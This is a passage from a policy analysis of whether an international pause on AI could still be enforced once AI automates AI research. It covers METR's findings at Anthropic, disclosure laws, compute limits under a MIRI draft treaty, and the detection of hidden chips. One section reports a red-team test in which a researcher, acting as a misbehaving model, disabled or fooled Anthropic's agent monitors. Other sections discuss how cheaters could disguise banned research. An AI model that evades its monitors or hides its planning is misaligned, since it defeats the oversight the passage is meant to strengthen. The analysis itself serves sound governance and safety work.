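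If the elasticity is below 1, the pace of research has a ceiling, so the doublings eventually lengthen however high r is. At an elasticity of exactly 1, each doubling of labour speeds research up by √2, or about 1.4. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − ½) times as long as the last, so the loop sustains itself only if r is above 2. Image recognition, with an r of 1.4, would fall short, as each doubling would take 1.16 times as long as the last. This correction applies to estimates that ignore compute, and Eth and Davidson's range already allows for it.

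Those who expect an explosion can reasonably reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments and both inputs grow together. Whether this works depends on how well small experiments predict results in the largest models. If methods that succeed on small models often fail on large ones, researchers have to test at full scale, which takes more compute as the largest models grow.

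Running research in parallel also has limits. The definition of r treats 12 researchers working for a month as equal to one working for a year, but in practice some of the 12 duplicate each other's work, and others wait for a result before they can choose what to try next. In the derivation this has the same effect as scarce compute, since doubling the number of copies less than doubles the pace of research. Running each copy faster would avoid the problem, because a faster researcher also reaches the next step sooner.

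Some gains can't reach AI researchers until a new model has been trained. At an r of 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, the seventh doubling would take only three months. If each new model needed a three-month training run, the schedule of runs would from then on limit how quickly those gains arrived. Companies can overlap their runs, as Anthropic seems to do, since its three unreleased models finished within about four months. They can also improve a model's tools and instructions without retraining it.

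Economic models offer another way to study the loop. "The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement", a July 2026 commentary by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham in METR's *Notes*, discusses a new paper that models how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

METR's investigators looked for such limits inside Anthropic and saw no sign that algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. Their understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and they say they are not confident in this conclusion. They also say they cannot rule out much faster progress within six months.

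Even with no bottleneck in sight, the acceleration at Anthropic does not prove that the loop can sustain itself. Feedback too weak for that can still speed up research while other inputs grow, and one input growing at Anthropic is its supply of chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The derivation describes AI improving AI on a fixed set of chips, which is also the situation a halt on new chips would create. Nobody has yet watched that happen for long enough to see whether the doublings get shorter.

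Forecasters have nonetheless changed their forecasts considerably. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk and had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, said he had been seriously wrong. He called METR's report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris now gives about a one in three chance that a company will build superintelligence within the next year. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. These forecasts mostly extend the recent trend. They would hold if r were above 1 or if outside inputs kept growing, and fail if the easy gains ran out first.

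### What speed does to a halt

The faster AI progresses, the further it advances while an agreement is being negotiated. If an agreement takes two years to reach, AI advances by two years of progress at the old pace, four at Anthropic's current pace, and ten at five times the old pace. The models that the parties meant to prevent could be in use before they signed, and the limits they had drafted, especially any on training compute, would be out of date.

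Faster progress also raises the reward for cheating on a halt. Suppose every party stops except one, which continues in secret with AI researchers running on a fixed set of chips. If its first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, how far it gets depends on r and on how long it goes undetected.

| Time before detection | Doublings at r = 0.7 | At r = 1 | At r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
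| 1 year | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 years | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 years | 4.5 | 8.0 | 17.9 |

In the first year, the starting speed matters much more than whether the acceleration sustains itself. If the first doubling took three months, a cheater with r at 0.7 would achieve 2.9 doublings in a year, more than a cheater with r at 1.2 who started at half the speed. After four years, the outcome depends almost entirely on r. Inspectors who could reliably find a secret project within a year would therefore not need to know r, and could concentrate on detecting projects sooner.

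Faster progress makes cheating harder to deter if it increases the gain from cheating. In a simple model, cheating brings a gain g if undetected and a penalty L if detected, and the chance of detection is p. Cheating is worthwhile when (1 − p) × g is greater than p × L, so deterring it requires p to be above g ÷ (g + L). If the gain and the penalty are equal, the chance of detection must be above 50%. If faster progress doubles the gain, the chance must be above 67%, and if it makes the gain five times as large, above 83%. Governments could raise the penalty to compensate, but a party that expects a decisive lead may doubt that anyone could still punish it.

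As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core plan is to "close the loop" of AI improving AI, it tells investors that it will otherwise lose to its rivals, and it will not slow down alone. Playtech reports that the founders also acknowledged, in a letter to investors, that safe development may require slowing the growth in capabilities, particularly when AI itself is driving it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for an industry-wide slowdown in September, while METR was still working inside the company. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. Faster progress gives every company that fears losing the race more reason to want an agreement to slow down, but a company that kept to it alone would also fall behind faster.

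A secret project would not necessarily match the pace of a frontier company, however. Anthropic's speed depends on a very large supply of chips. If research output is proportional to compute, a project with a hundredth of the chips would need 50 years for the doubling that takes the full supply six months. Limits on parallel research would narrow this gap. If a hundred times the chips produced only ten times the research, the same project would need five years. So the bottlenecks that make runaway acceleration less likely at the largest companies would also leave a small, hidden group less far behind.

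## Finding out what outsiders can see of automated research

METR could estimate the pace of research at Anthropic because the company gave it eleven weeks of access that no law required. The assessment covered no other developer, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic is unusual. A government planning a halt would need the same information about every frontier company early enough to act on it.

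### How automation could hide progress

Human researchers publish papers, talk to friends at other companies and change jobs, so their discoveries reach rivals and eventually the public. An AI agent that finds a better way to train models records it in its company's own files and doesn't move to a competitor. As agents take over the research, fewer people know how far it has advanced and could warn outsiders.

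Better methods also leave little physical trace. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips makes its methods three times as efficient, the low end of the yearly estimates Barnett cites. It can now do what would have taken 300,000 chips, without buying more chips or drawing more power. Rivals may work out some of this from the price and quality of its next model, but only once the company sells it.

A company may never sell the model it uses for research. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had built a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company had no plans to release it. Companies have good reasons to hold a model back, such as safety concerns or a shortage of chips to serve customers. But a model that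 is too costly or risky to sell could still be very useful for research.

The same delay in releasing models hides more progress when AI advances faster. If a company keeps each model to itself for three months while AI advances at 1.9 times the old pace, the public is behind by what used to be nearly six months of progress. Toner and colleagues expect the gap between public and internal systems to widen for this reason, which would make it harder for outsiders to help manage the risks.

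These possibilities led the CSET workshop of July 2025 to its main conclusion, that automated AI research is a potential source of "major strategic surprise". The closed workshop lasted a day and a half and included researchers, forecasters and policy experts from frontier companies, government, universities and civil society. They worried that research could accelerate enormously inside a company while outsiders noticed little until the company used the resulting systems, with sudden and very large effects. Participants disagreed widely about how likely this was, but most agreed that it was possible and that governments should prepare for it.

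Evidence from the workshop indicated that companies already used AI heavily in their research, often models they had not yet released. One researcher said that on well-chosen tasks AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier company described using internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. Toner and colleagues also cite a study in which AI slowed some programmers down. Together, this evidence shows that the conditions for a surprise existed in 2025, but not that anyone was hiding an acceleration. That part of the conclusion rested on argument until METR's assessment partly tested it.

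### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR learned a lot from a small assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. METR also reviewed data on headcount and on how much employees used AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

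Those records raised METR's estimate of the speed-up and made a one-off jump look less likely, because they covered models that outsiders had never seen.

Brinsa considers the date a model becomes available to most of a company's employees one of the most useful in the assessment. It places an unreleased model on the same timeline as public ones and, unlike a release date, marks roughly when the model could start to speed up research. A company could report this date without disclosing anything about how it built the model.

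Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and METR had the right to say when a redaction mattered. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Some of the removed material was so sensitive that METR had trouble describing what was missing. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

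The evidence that remains leaves much uncertain. Brinsa reports that the measured speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the assumed distribution of difficulty among the test questions, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR settled on a figure near 2 partly because of evidence that readers cannot see. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions also cover the analysis of bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

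Anthropic made the redactions because the details could help rivals go faster, which McCandlish thinks would worsen the risks that concern METR. This argument is serious, because if the cause is a particular way of using agents, a public description could speed up several companies at once. But it applies only to publishing the evidence, and doesn't explain why a government shouldn't see it in confidence.

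How much companies let outsiders disclose also seems to depend on what is being assessed. Earlier in 2026 METR assessed the danger of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no company redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Revealing weak safeguards embarrasses a company but does little to help its competitors build better models, whereas revealing what makes research faster could help them a great deal. If so, companies will be most secretive about the evidence most needed to judge whether a halt is feasible.

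### The public report and the private one

METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version put the speed-up below 2. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. The company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

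In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public version of the report gave the speed-up as "less than two", so readers could not tell whether it was 1.2 or the 1.97 that METR calculated from the private numbers. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

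The public learned of this on 5 November, almost four months after the date the report covered. By METR's estimate, Anthropic would have made progress in that time that used to take it about seven months. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months. Since the company finished training three models between July and October, it could train a model, put it to work and replace it between one report and the next.

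Still, Anthropic disclosed much that it could have kept quiet. The same report disclosed Model 2 and that the company had left its bioweapon filters off for some contractors' conversations for eleven months. Mowshowitz, who had expected little from these reports, was won over by how much "rather alarming" information the company had volunteered. Outside review can also improve a report after publication. METR expected Anthropic to amend its February report along the lines the reviewers had discussed with it. Anthropic decided what to disclose, and any corrections also needed its consent.

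### Signs that need access and signs that do not

Analysts without access can still learn a good deal about a company's physical resources. What they mostly cannot learn is how it uses them.

| Sign | Needs access? | What it could reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | No | An upper limit on training, experiments and agents | How the company divides its chips |
| Power use | No | Whether the chips are busy | Whether they serve customers or do research |
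| Data-centre construction | No | Compute that will be available in the next few years | What the company will use it for |
| Release dates and public scores | No | The pace of progress in released models | Models that only employees use |
| Research logs | Yes | Who sets the tasks, and how often people step in | Work on machines that keep no logs |
| Internal benchmark scores | Yes | The pace of progress including unreleased models | What caused it |
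| Staff interviews | Yes | Where people still make the decisions | Reliable figures |

An analyst could try to estimate how much automated research a company does by subtracting the chips its customers use from its total. Suppose a company has a million chips, and its revenue suggests that customers use between 40% and 60% of them. That leaves between 400,000 and 600,000 for training, experiments and agents. If the company tripled the chips that run its research agents from 50,000 to 150,000, the analyst could not detect the change within that range. The estimate would be useful only if agents used most of the remaining chips.

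Outside signs are more informative when combined. If a company's public scores accelerate while its stock of chips grows at the usual rate and its headcount barely changes, something else must be speeding up the research. That could be AI, a breakthrough or a new source of data. METR, which had inside access, still attributed part of the late-2025 acceleration to causes other than AI.

Even insiders can find it hard to tell how much AI is speeding up research. Anthropic researchers told METR that AI had sped up their work, but one thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the company's speed-up. Brinsa reports that the company's staff had no consensus on how much of it came from AI. Toner and colleagues anticipated this difficulty, noting that experts who expect an explosion and those who expect a plateau start from different assumptions about how research works, so each group can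 fit the same new data into its own view.

Interviews and logs are more useful than benchmark scores for judging whether stopping the researchers would still halt progress. Benchmark scores show how fast models are improving, but only people and records inside the company can show what happens when nobody gives the agents instructions.

### What companies have to report

In January 2026, Toner and colleagues found that knowledge of automated research depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. The first laws on frontier AI existed by then, but they did not focus on signs of automation.

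California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers models that a company uses only internally. The largest developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from such use, and must send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. The Act defines catastrophic risk in terms of mass casualties or damage above a billion dollars, for instance from a model that evades its developer's control. A company could therefore comply without disclosing how much of its research is done by AI or how fast its unreleased models are improving. The public would not see the summaries, because the Act exempts them from public records requests.

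New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach and gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. An incident report could reveal that an agent had broken out of its test environment, but not that agents had taken over most of a laboratory's work, because that alone would not be a safety incident.

The European Union's AI Act is harder to interpret. Most of its duties for developers of general-purpose models begin when they place a model on the European market. Its preamble says that those duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, with some exceptions. But the next sentence says that models posing "systemic risk", the category meant for the most powerful ones, should always be subject to the relevant duties. A company could therefore argue that its unreleased frontier model is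 exempt, and the Commission could disagree.

One of the clearest disclosures so far came under securities law rather than AI safety law. Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration in a prospectus for investors, which must include the facts important to people buying shares. That duty does not apply to a private company that is not raising money from the public, and it will not produce the technical evidence. Congress already has a stronger tool in the subpoena. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and he thinks Congress should demand METR's full report.

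### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside the leading AI companies, and named METR as a suitable one. KSL reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea of giving independent evaluators access like that of employees. McCandlish said METR's assessment was separate from this commitment, since it began earlier in the year, but that it was a good example of why evaluators are useful.

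Permanent evaluators would fix the problem of timing, because they could see a model on the day staff began to use it rather than months later. They could also watch whether people were still correcting the agents or merely approving their work, and they might notice things they had not known to ask about. The work would take few people, at least at first. If each company needed the two and a half people that METR used at Anthropic, five companies would need about a dozen.

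The terms of the evaluators' access determine what they could tell anyone else. Under its arrangement, METR could state its conclusions but not show most of the evidence. That is enough to raise an alarm, but probably not to persuade a rival government to accept a costly halt, because that government would have to trust an organisation that the company had invited in. Evaluators would also be present only at companies that agreed to have them, and a voluntary commitment gives them no right to stay if a company changes its mind.

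### Whether agents' logs would be easier to audit

Automation could well make research more visible. Human researchers may have their best ideas away from work, and nobody records the conversations in which colleagues improve them. An AI agent works through typed commands and messages, and its company can store all of them. An auditor could in principle trace a discovery back through every failed experiment to the instruction that started it, which laboratory notebooks don't allow.

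A test inside Anthropic gives this view some support. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks at the company testing the software that monitors Anthropic's agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately, however, if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would have great difficulty getting past the monitors. Presumably this is because a model writes out much of its planning where a monitor can read it, whereas a person can plan without writing anything down.

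Nobody could read everything that 10,000 automated researchers write, but an auditor could read a random sample. If 1% of agents' sessions involved banned research, reading 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the company had run a hundred thousand sessions or a hundred million. If only one session in 10,000 was illicit, the auditor would have to read about 30,000 for the same chance, and would need help from AI reviewers, which can be too lenient. Sampling also works only if the auditor recognises banned research when reading it, which would become harder if agents began to communicate in forms that people cannot follow.

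METR's test also concerned a model acting against its company's wishes, but an inspector enforcing a halt might face a company, or a state, that wanted the agents to do the banned work. Such a company would control the logs and could edit them, delete them or run the agents on machines that kept none. Inspectors could then trust the logs only if they could verify that nobody had altered them and that they accounted for all the company's computing.

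Evaluators could use the logs to judge how much research continues without instructions, and might need to see only samples. A regulator enforcing a halt would need the legal power to choose the samples itself, at times the company could not predict. Under an agreement between the United States and China, each side would want some assurance about the other's laboratories. McCandlish's objection is strongest here, because a competitor would want to steal a complete record of how agents improved a model. The two sides could perhaps agree on a search program that runs on each laboratory's own computers and gives inspectors only its findings. They would have to decide beforehand what banned research looks like in the logs, and they would still need to know that nobody was doing it on other chips.

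## Checking whether a halt through control of compute would still work

Inspectors can learn from agents' logs only what happened on the chips that produced them. If a halt can no longer rely on researchers stopping work, it has to cover every chip, anywhere, that could continue the research. Automation makes this easier in one way and harder in several.

### Why controlling chips might be enough

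A person can work out a better training method with pen and paper, but an AI system can't think unless a chip is running it. Testing the method takes additional chips. A government that cut the power to a fully automated laboratory would therefore stop both the researchers and their experiments. Cutting the power to a laboratory staffed by people would stop the experiments, but the staff could keep planning. Automation therefore makes controlling compute a more effective way to halt research than it was before, provided the government can find the chips, while controlling people becomes less effective.

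A shortage of chips might also slow the research long before a government stepped in. In one model in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, software progress reaches at most about 30 times its present pace, even with unlimited AI researchers.

Governments could also control chips where they are made. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. With so few factories to watch, governments could in the worst case stop all production. China is building its own supply chain, but Scher and colleagues still think monitoring existing production is quite feasible.

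Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing a halt into three jobs: preventing violations at declared sites, getting new chips into those sites, and finding hidden chips. They expect the first two to stay feasible even if a violation needed very few chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail, because a small cluster looks like any other equipment in any other building. Two of the eight proposals they compared, including the "Compute Pause Button" of Al Ramiah and colleagues, contain no measure for finding hidden chips. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, leaving aside law, commerce and national sovereignty, and only specialised AI chips.

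### The compute rules in the MIRI draft

Only one of the eight proposals, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, would gather the world's AI chips into monitored sites. Besides placing limits on researchers, it regulates chips from manufacture to use.

The rules start from the size of training runs, which the draft counts in FLOP, the arithmetic operations that chips perform. The table gives times for 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, running at a realistic but optimistic speed.

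| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval, under monitoring | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Over 2 years |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, on a model older than the agreement | Banned | Over 73 days |

The ban would have covered well-known models such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the limit slightly below these amounts to leave a margin for better methods. A developer who wanted to train in the middle band would hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. On-site inspectors from the United States and China would each have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only methods on an approved list.

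These limits would be hard to enforce unless inspectors knew where the chips were. Within 120 days of the agreement, each state would have to locate every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared site. The draft exempts smaller clusters because they would need two years to complete a training run of the banned size. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of smaller non-exempt clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely. States would update their registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chip.

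Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. States outside the agreement normally could not buy the chips or the machines that make them. The United States and China could also cap yearly production so that no state could build up a large stock and then leave the agreement.

Inspectors would use cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic to check what the chips at the declared sites were doing. They would also rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If the inspectors still could not be sure, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and the inspectors would confirm that the chips stayed off.

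Under the draft, the United States and China would each verify compliance using their own intelligence agencies, so neither would have to trust a neutral body. The agreement's technical body would share everything it learned with both. Either country could request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host state would have to open the site within 24 hours. But an inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose only initial members are these two countries, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would alarm the other country, which could respond by leaving the agreement, but inspectors still would not get into the site.

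Scher and colleagues believed that the whole package would be technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but they warned that better AI could undermine it. Automated research would do so by making inference a source of progress, speeding up the improvement of methods, and making old copies of models dangerous.

### Watching models that only run

The draft lets companies keep running the models they already have, so its inspectors mainly have to tell training from inference. They can do this physically because, with the methods of 2025, chips exchange far more data during training than during inference. A data centre restricted to slow connections between chips can serve a chatbot but can't train a large model.

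Automated research could get around that restriction. Agents that read papers, propose methods and write code can run on models that are already trained. Their experiments involve training, but many could stay below 10²² FLOP, where the draft requires no approval. A thousand H100s could complete about eight runs of that size in a day, and a small run can fit on one machine, so slow connections between machines wouldn't affect it.

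Barnett sees two ways to control inference once models can do AI research. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, or they could check that chips run only approved models.

The search for forbidden work would depend on tools that hardly exist yet. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the policy institute IFP, describe four kinds:

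- Meters attached to a data centre's equipment record signals such as power draw, from which inspectors infer the type of work.
- Secure mechanisms built into chips let an operator prove certain facts about how it uses them.
- Spot checks rerun a small sample of the work to see whether it matches what the operator declared.
- A trusted AI inspector reads the confidential records, reports only whether anyone broke the agreement, and then has its memory wiped.

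IFP considers none of these mature and estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side of verification. It suggests prizes for teams that can classify a data centre's work from its meter readings. Even with better meters, it would probably be hard to identify AI research. An agent that speeds up a bank's database and one that speeds up a training program both write and test code, so their chips would presumably draw power in much the same way.

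Inspectors would therefore need to examine the content of the work. AI companies already do this to find customers who are trying to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how complete that monitoring is.

Forbidden research is much easier to catch when there is more of it. Suppose a data centre runs a million agent sessions a day, and a detector flags 90% of the sessions that involve banned research and 1% of the others. If one session in 1,000 is banned, the detector flags about 10,900 a day, of which 900 are real violations. Inspectors would have to read about 12 flagged sessions to find each violation, which is manageable. If only one session in a million is banned, they would have to read about 11,000. These numbers are illustrative, but a programme large enough to make rapid progress would also be the easiest to catch. An operator could lower the 90%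 detection rate by breaking the research into pieces that each look like ordinary programming.

If inspectors approved models instead of work, they would not have to read millions of sessions. They would check that each chip ran a model from a list of those too weak to do AI research. But a model good enough to do AI research would also be among the best at law, medicine and ordinary programming, and customers who used it for other work would lose it. Barnett wants a halt to leave existing models in use partly because that limits its economic and political downsides. If governments waited longer, they would have to withdraw more valuable models.

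If neither approach gave enough assurance, inspectors could still have the chips switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to remain reliable for any declared site, because the operator can cut the power to all its chips from a single point. IFP warns that an agreement reached with today's tools would probably need large-scale inspections or data-centre shutdowns, so "pacing" AI development could become "a euphemism for pausing it". A halt would therefore still be possible after automated research for chips that inspectors have found, but it would be much more expensive.

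### How quickly the limit wears out

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, a hundred times the MIRI limit. If better methods cut the compute it needs by a hundredfold, someone could train it within the limit. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, the low end of the range Barnett cites, this takes log 100 ÷ log 3, or 4.2 years. The next table gives the same calculation for the high end of that range, for both rates at double the pace, and for a further hundredfold fall, after which the training run would need no approval.

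| Reduction in compute needed per year | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Time until 10²² FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 3 times, at double the pace (9 times) | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |
| 60 times, at double the pace (3,600 times) | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

The high end of the range may be too high. Aaron Scher, who also worked on the MIRI draft and whose work Barnett cites for the range, has warned that gaps in the data make some of the trends look too steep. GPT-4 is the first model in the data to score above 5 on an index of model quality. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 8.3, but Scher had to leave it out because its training compute is unknown. Using GPT-4 as the starting point instead overstates how much the training compute needed for a score above 5 fell with later models.

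The doubled rates are plausible but unproven. Anthropic's models have been improving nearly twice as fast as before, but capability scores can rise without an equal fall in the compute needed for a given capability. Nobody has shown that this compute requirement is falling faster than it used to.

Governments could respond by lowering the limit. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could do so immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. The exemption for small clusters would also have to shrink. The draft exempts 16 H100s because they would take two years to reach the limit. If the limit fell a hundredfold, keeping that two-year margin would mean exempting only 0.16 of an H100. Inspectors would then have to monitor every AI chip and probably many ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt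 that monitoring ordinary computers would be feasible or justified.

The limit becomes less effective only while someone keeps finding better methods. A halt that stopped research would also stop this decline, apart from the effect of improvements that companies had found earlier and kept to themselves. The rates in the table apply when research continues freely. During a halt, the relevant rate would be the one that hidden chips and disguised work at declared sites could achieve.

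### Copies that nobody can prove deleted

If the United States and China agreed to delete every model able to do AI research, and both did so honestly, neither could prove it to the other. Barnett points out that even tamper-proof records of every copy made during training would not be enough. Someone with access to the hardware can sometimes reconstruct data from the physical signals a chip gives off, such as changes in its power use. A developer has far better access to its own hardware than any thief, so inspectors would have to suspect the company doing the deleting.

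Inspectors who arrive after the model exists also can't rule out that someone has already copied it. Barnett concludes that creating such a model should at least trigger monitoring of the developer's inference and surveillance to guard against removal of the weights, but he adds that even this may fail.

The problem also undermines the exemption for small clusters. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold the one-terabyte weights of a leading downloadable model. A model of that size capable of AI research could therefore run on a cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored.

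Secrecy would give only a short delay if AI development continued. IFP estimates that Chinese and openly downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about eight months. If that lag persists, a freely available equivalent would follow the first research-capable model within a year, and deleting the original would then not remove the capability.

A copy of an AI model does nothing until somebody runs it. A government that controlled every group of chips large enough to make a copy useful could therefore maintain a halt even if a thousand copies remained on portable drives. Being unable to prove that every copy was deleted would defeat a halt only if people could also hide that many chips.

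### How much research a hidden cluster could do

Large clusters are hard to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues think that finding 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy and that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult, and they are unsure about 1,000.

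A determined state could build underground or power a site with a reactor like those on warships, some of which produce over 100 megawatts. Newer chips would also help. *Mechanisms to Verify* estimates that chip performance for the same power grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so a 10-megawatt site could hold about four times as much computing power three years from now. The MIRI draft would slow this trend by banning research on more efficient AI chips.

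How far such a cluster could advance AI depends on how research output scales with compute. Output might rise in proportion to the number of chips, or it might only double when research compute quadruples, as *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes. The next table uses both assumptions to compare a hidden cluster with a frontier company that devotes either 500,000 or 100,000 H100s to research and training. It also assumes that AI could do all the research without people.

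| Hidden H100s | Compared with a company using 500,000 | Compared with a company using 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 16, the largest cluster the MIRI draft exempts | 0.003% to 0.6% of its pace | 0.02% to 1.3% |
| 1,000, which inspectors might or might not find | 0.2% to 4.5% | 1% to 10% |
| 10,000, about the size that satellites can miss | 2% to 14% | 10% to 32% |

The sizes come from the sources above, but the company's chip numbers are assumptions, because companies don't publish how many chips they use for research. Across the range, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could do between 2% and 32% of a frontier company's research. The true figure is probably below the top of that range, because a small cluster can't test methods at the scale of the largest models.

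At such a pace the MIRI limit would last much longer. If one frontier company could sustain the rates of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, the hidden cluster would need 13 to 210 years for a hundredfold improvement at the low rate and about four to 56 years at the high rate. These times would be shorter if each gain sped up the cluster's later research. Even so, governments would probably have years to find a single hidden cluster before it made their limits obsolete.

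The same cluster would be much more dangerous if used for training, since its owner could ignore the limits from the first day. If 16 H100s take two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP, 10,000 of them take about 28 hours. Such a cluster may even be large enough to train a frontier model, so someone with stolen methods could build a large model without making any discovery. This danger exists whether or not AI does the research, but automated research would do the work of the engineers that such a project now has to recruit.

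A state could also use many hidden clusters. One large training run is hard to split among distant sites, though methods are improving. Agents on separate research problems are easier to spread out because they need to exchange little more than text. Fifty sites with 10,000 H100s each would match the larger of the two companies in the table.

Enough chips may be missing from public records to fill such sites. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how Epoch AI tried to account for 20.2 million AI chips using public sources. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. Hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Most of these probably belong to ordinary firms that nobody has written about, and a government could trace many of them with sales records and legal powers that Epoch AI lacks. The number of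 chips without a known owner is therefore an upper limit on how many may be hidden.

More sites also mean more builders, more power connections and more chances of discovery. If inspectors had an independent 10% chance of finding each site in a year, they would have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one of 50. Finding one would prove that the state was cheating, though it would not reveal the other 49.

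### How long a rival would have to respond

Finding a secret project is useful only if other states still have time to act. Gan models how long a secret project would take to catch up when two countries agree to pause, with one six months behind the other. Both keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months. If the follower secretly restarted development at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months because it would have 16 times as much compute.

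This leaves the leader less time to respond, so it has to pay for more monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, monitoring costs a country more than the pause is worth once the response time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the pause worthwhile until month 31.8, and doubling it would make the pause unworkable from the first day. The two countries could also extend the pause to month 25.5 by doing matched safety research that each could verify.

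These results come from one scenario with assumed values, and Gan does not offer them as forecasts. They still raise a difficulty for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a five-year pause by the United States and China from 2035 to 2040. In Gan's example, even cheap monitoring supports a pause for barely half that time. Gan also counts only the financial cost of monitoring. A government that feared what foreign inspectors might learn at its data centres would value the pause less, and cooperation could end sooner.

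The response time shrinks because compute grows, so governments could slow the decline by limiting new chips. The production cap in the MIRI draft would have this effect, although Gan did not test it. Scher and colleagues also considered dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected the idea because they thought monitoring was feasible and did not want to give up the benefits of current AI. Their argument is weaker if models can do research, because the monitoring they had in mind mostly covered training.

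### Stops that companies and governments made in 2026

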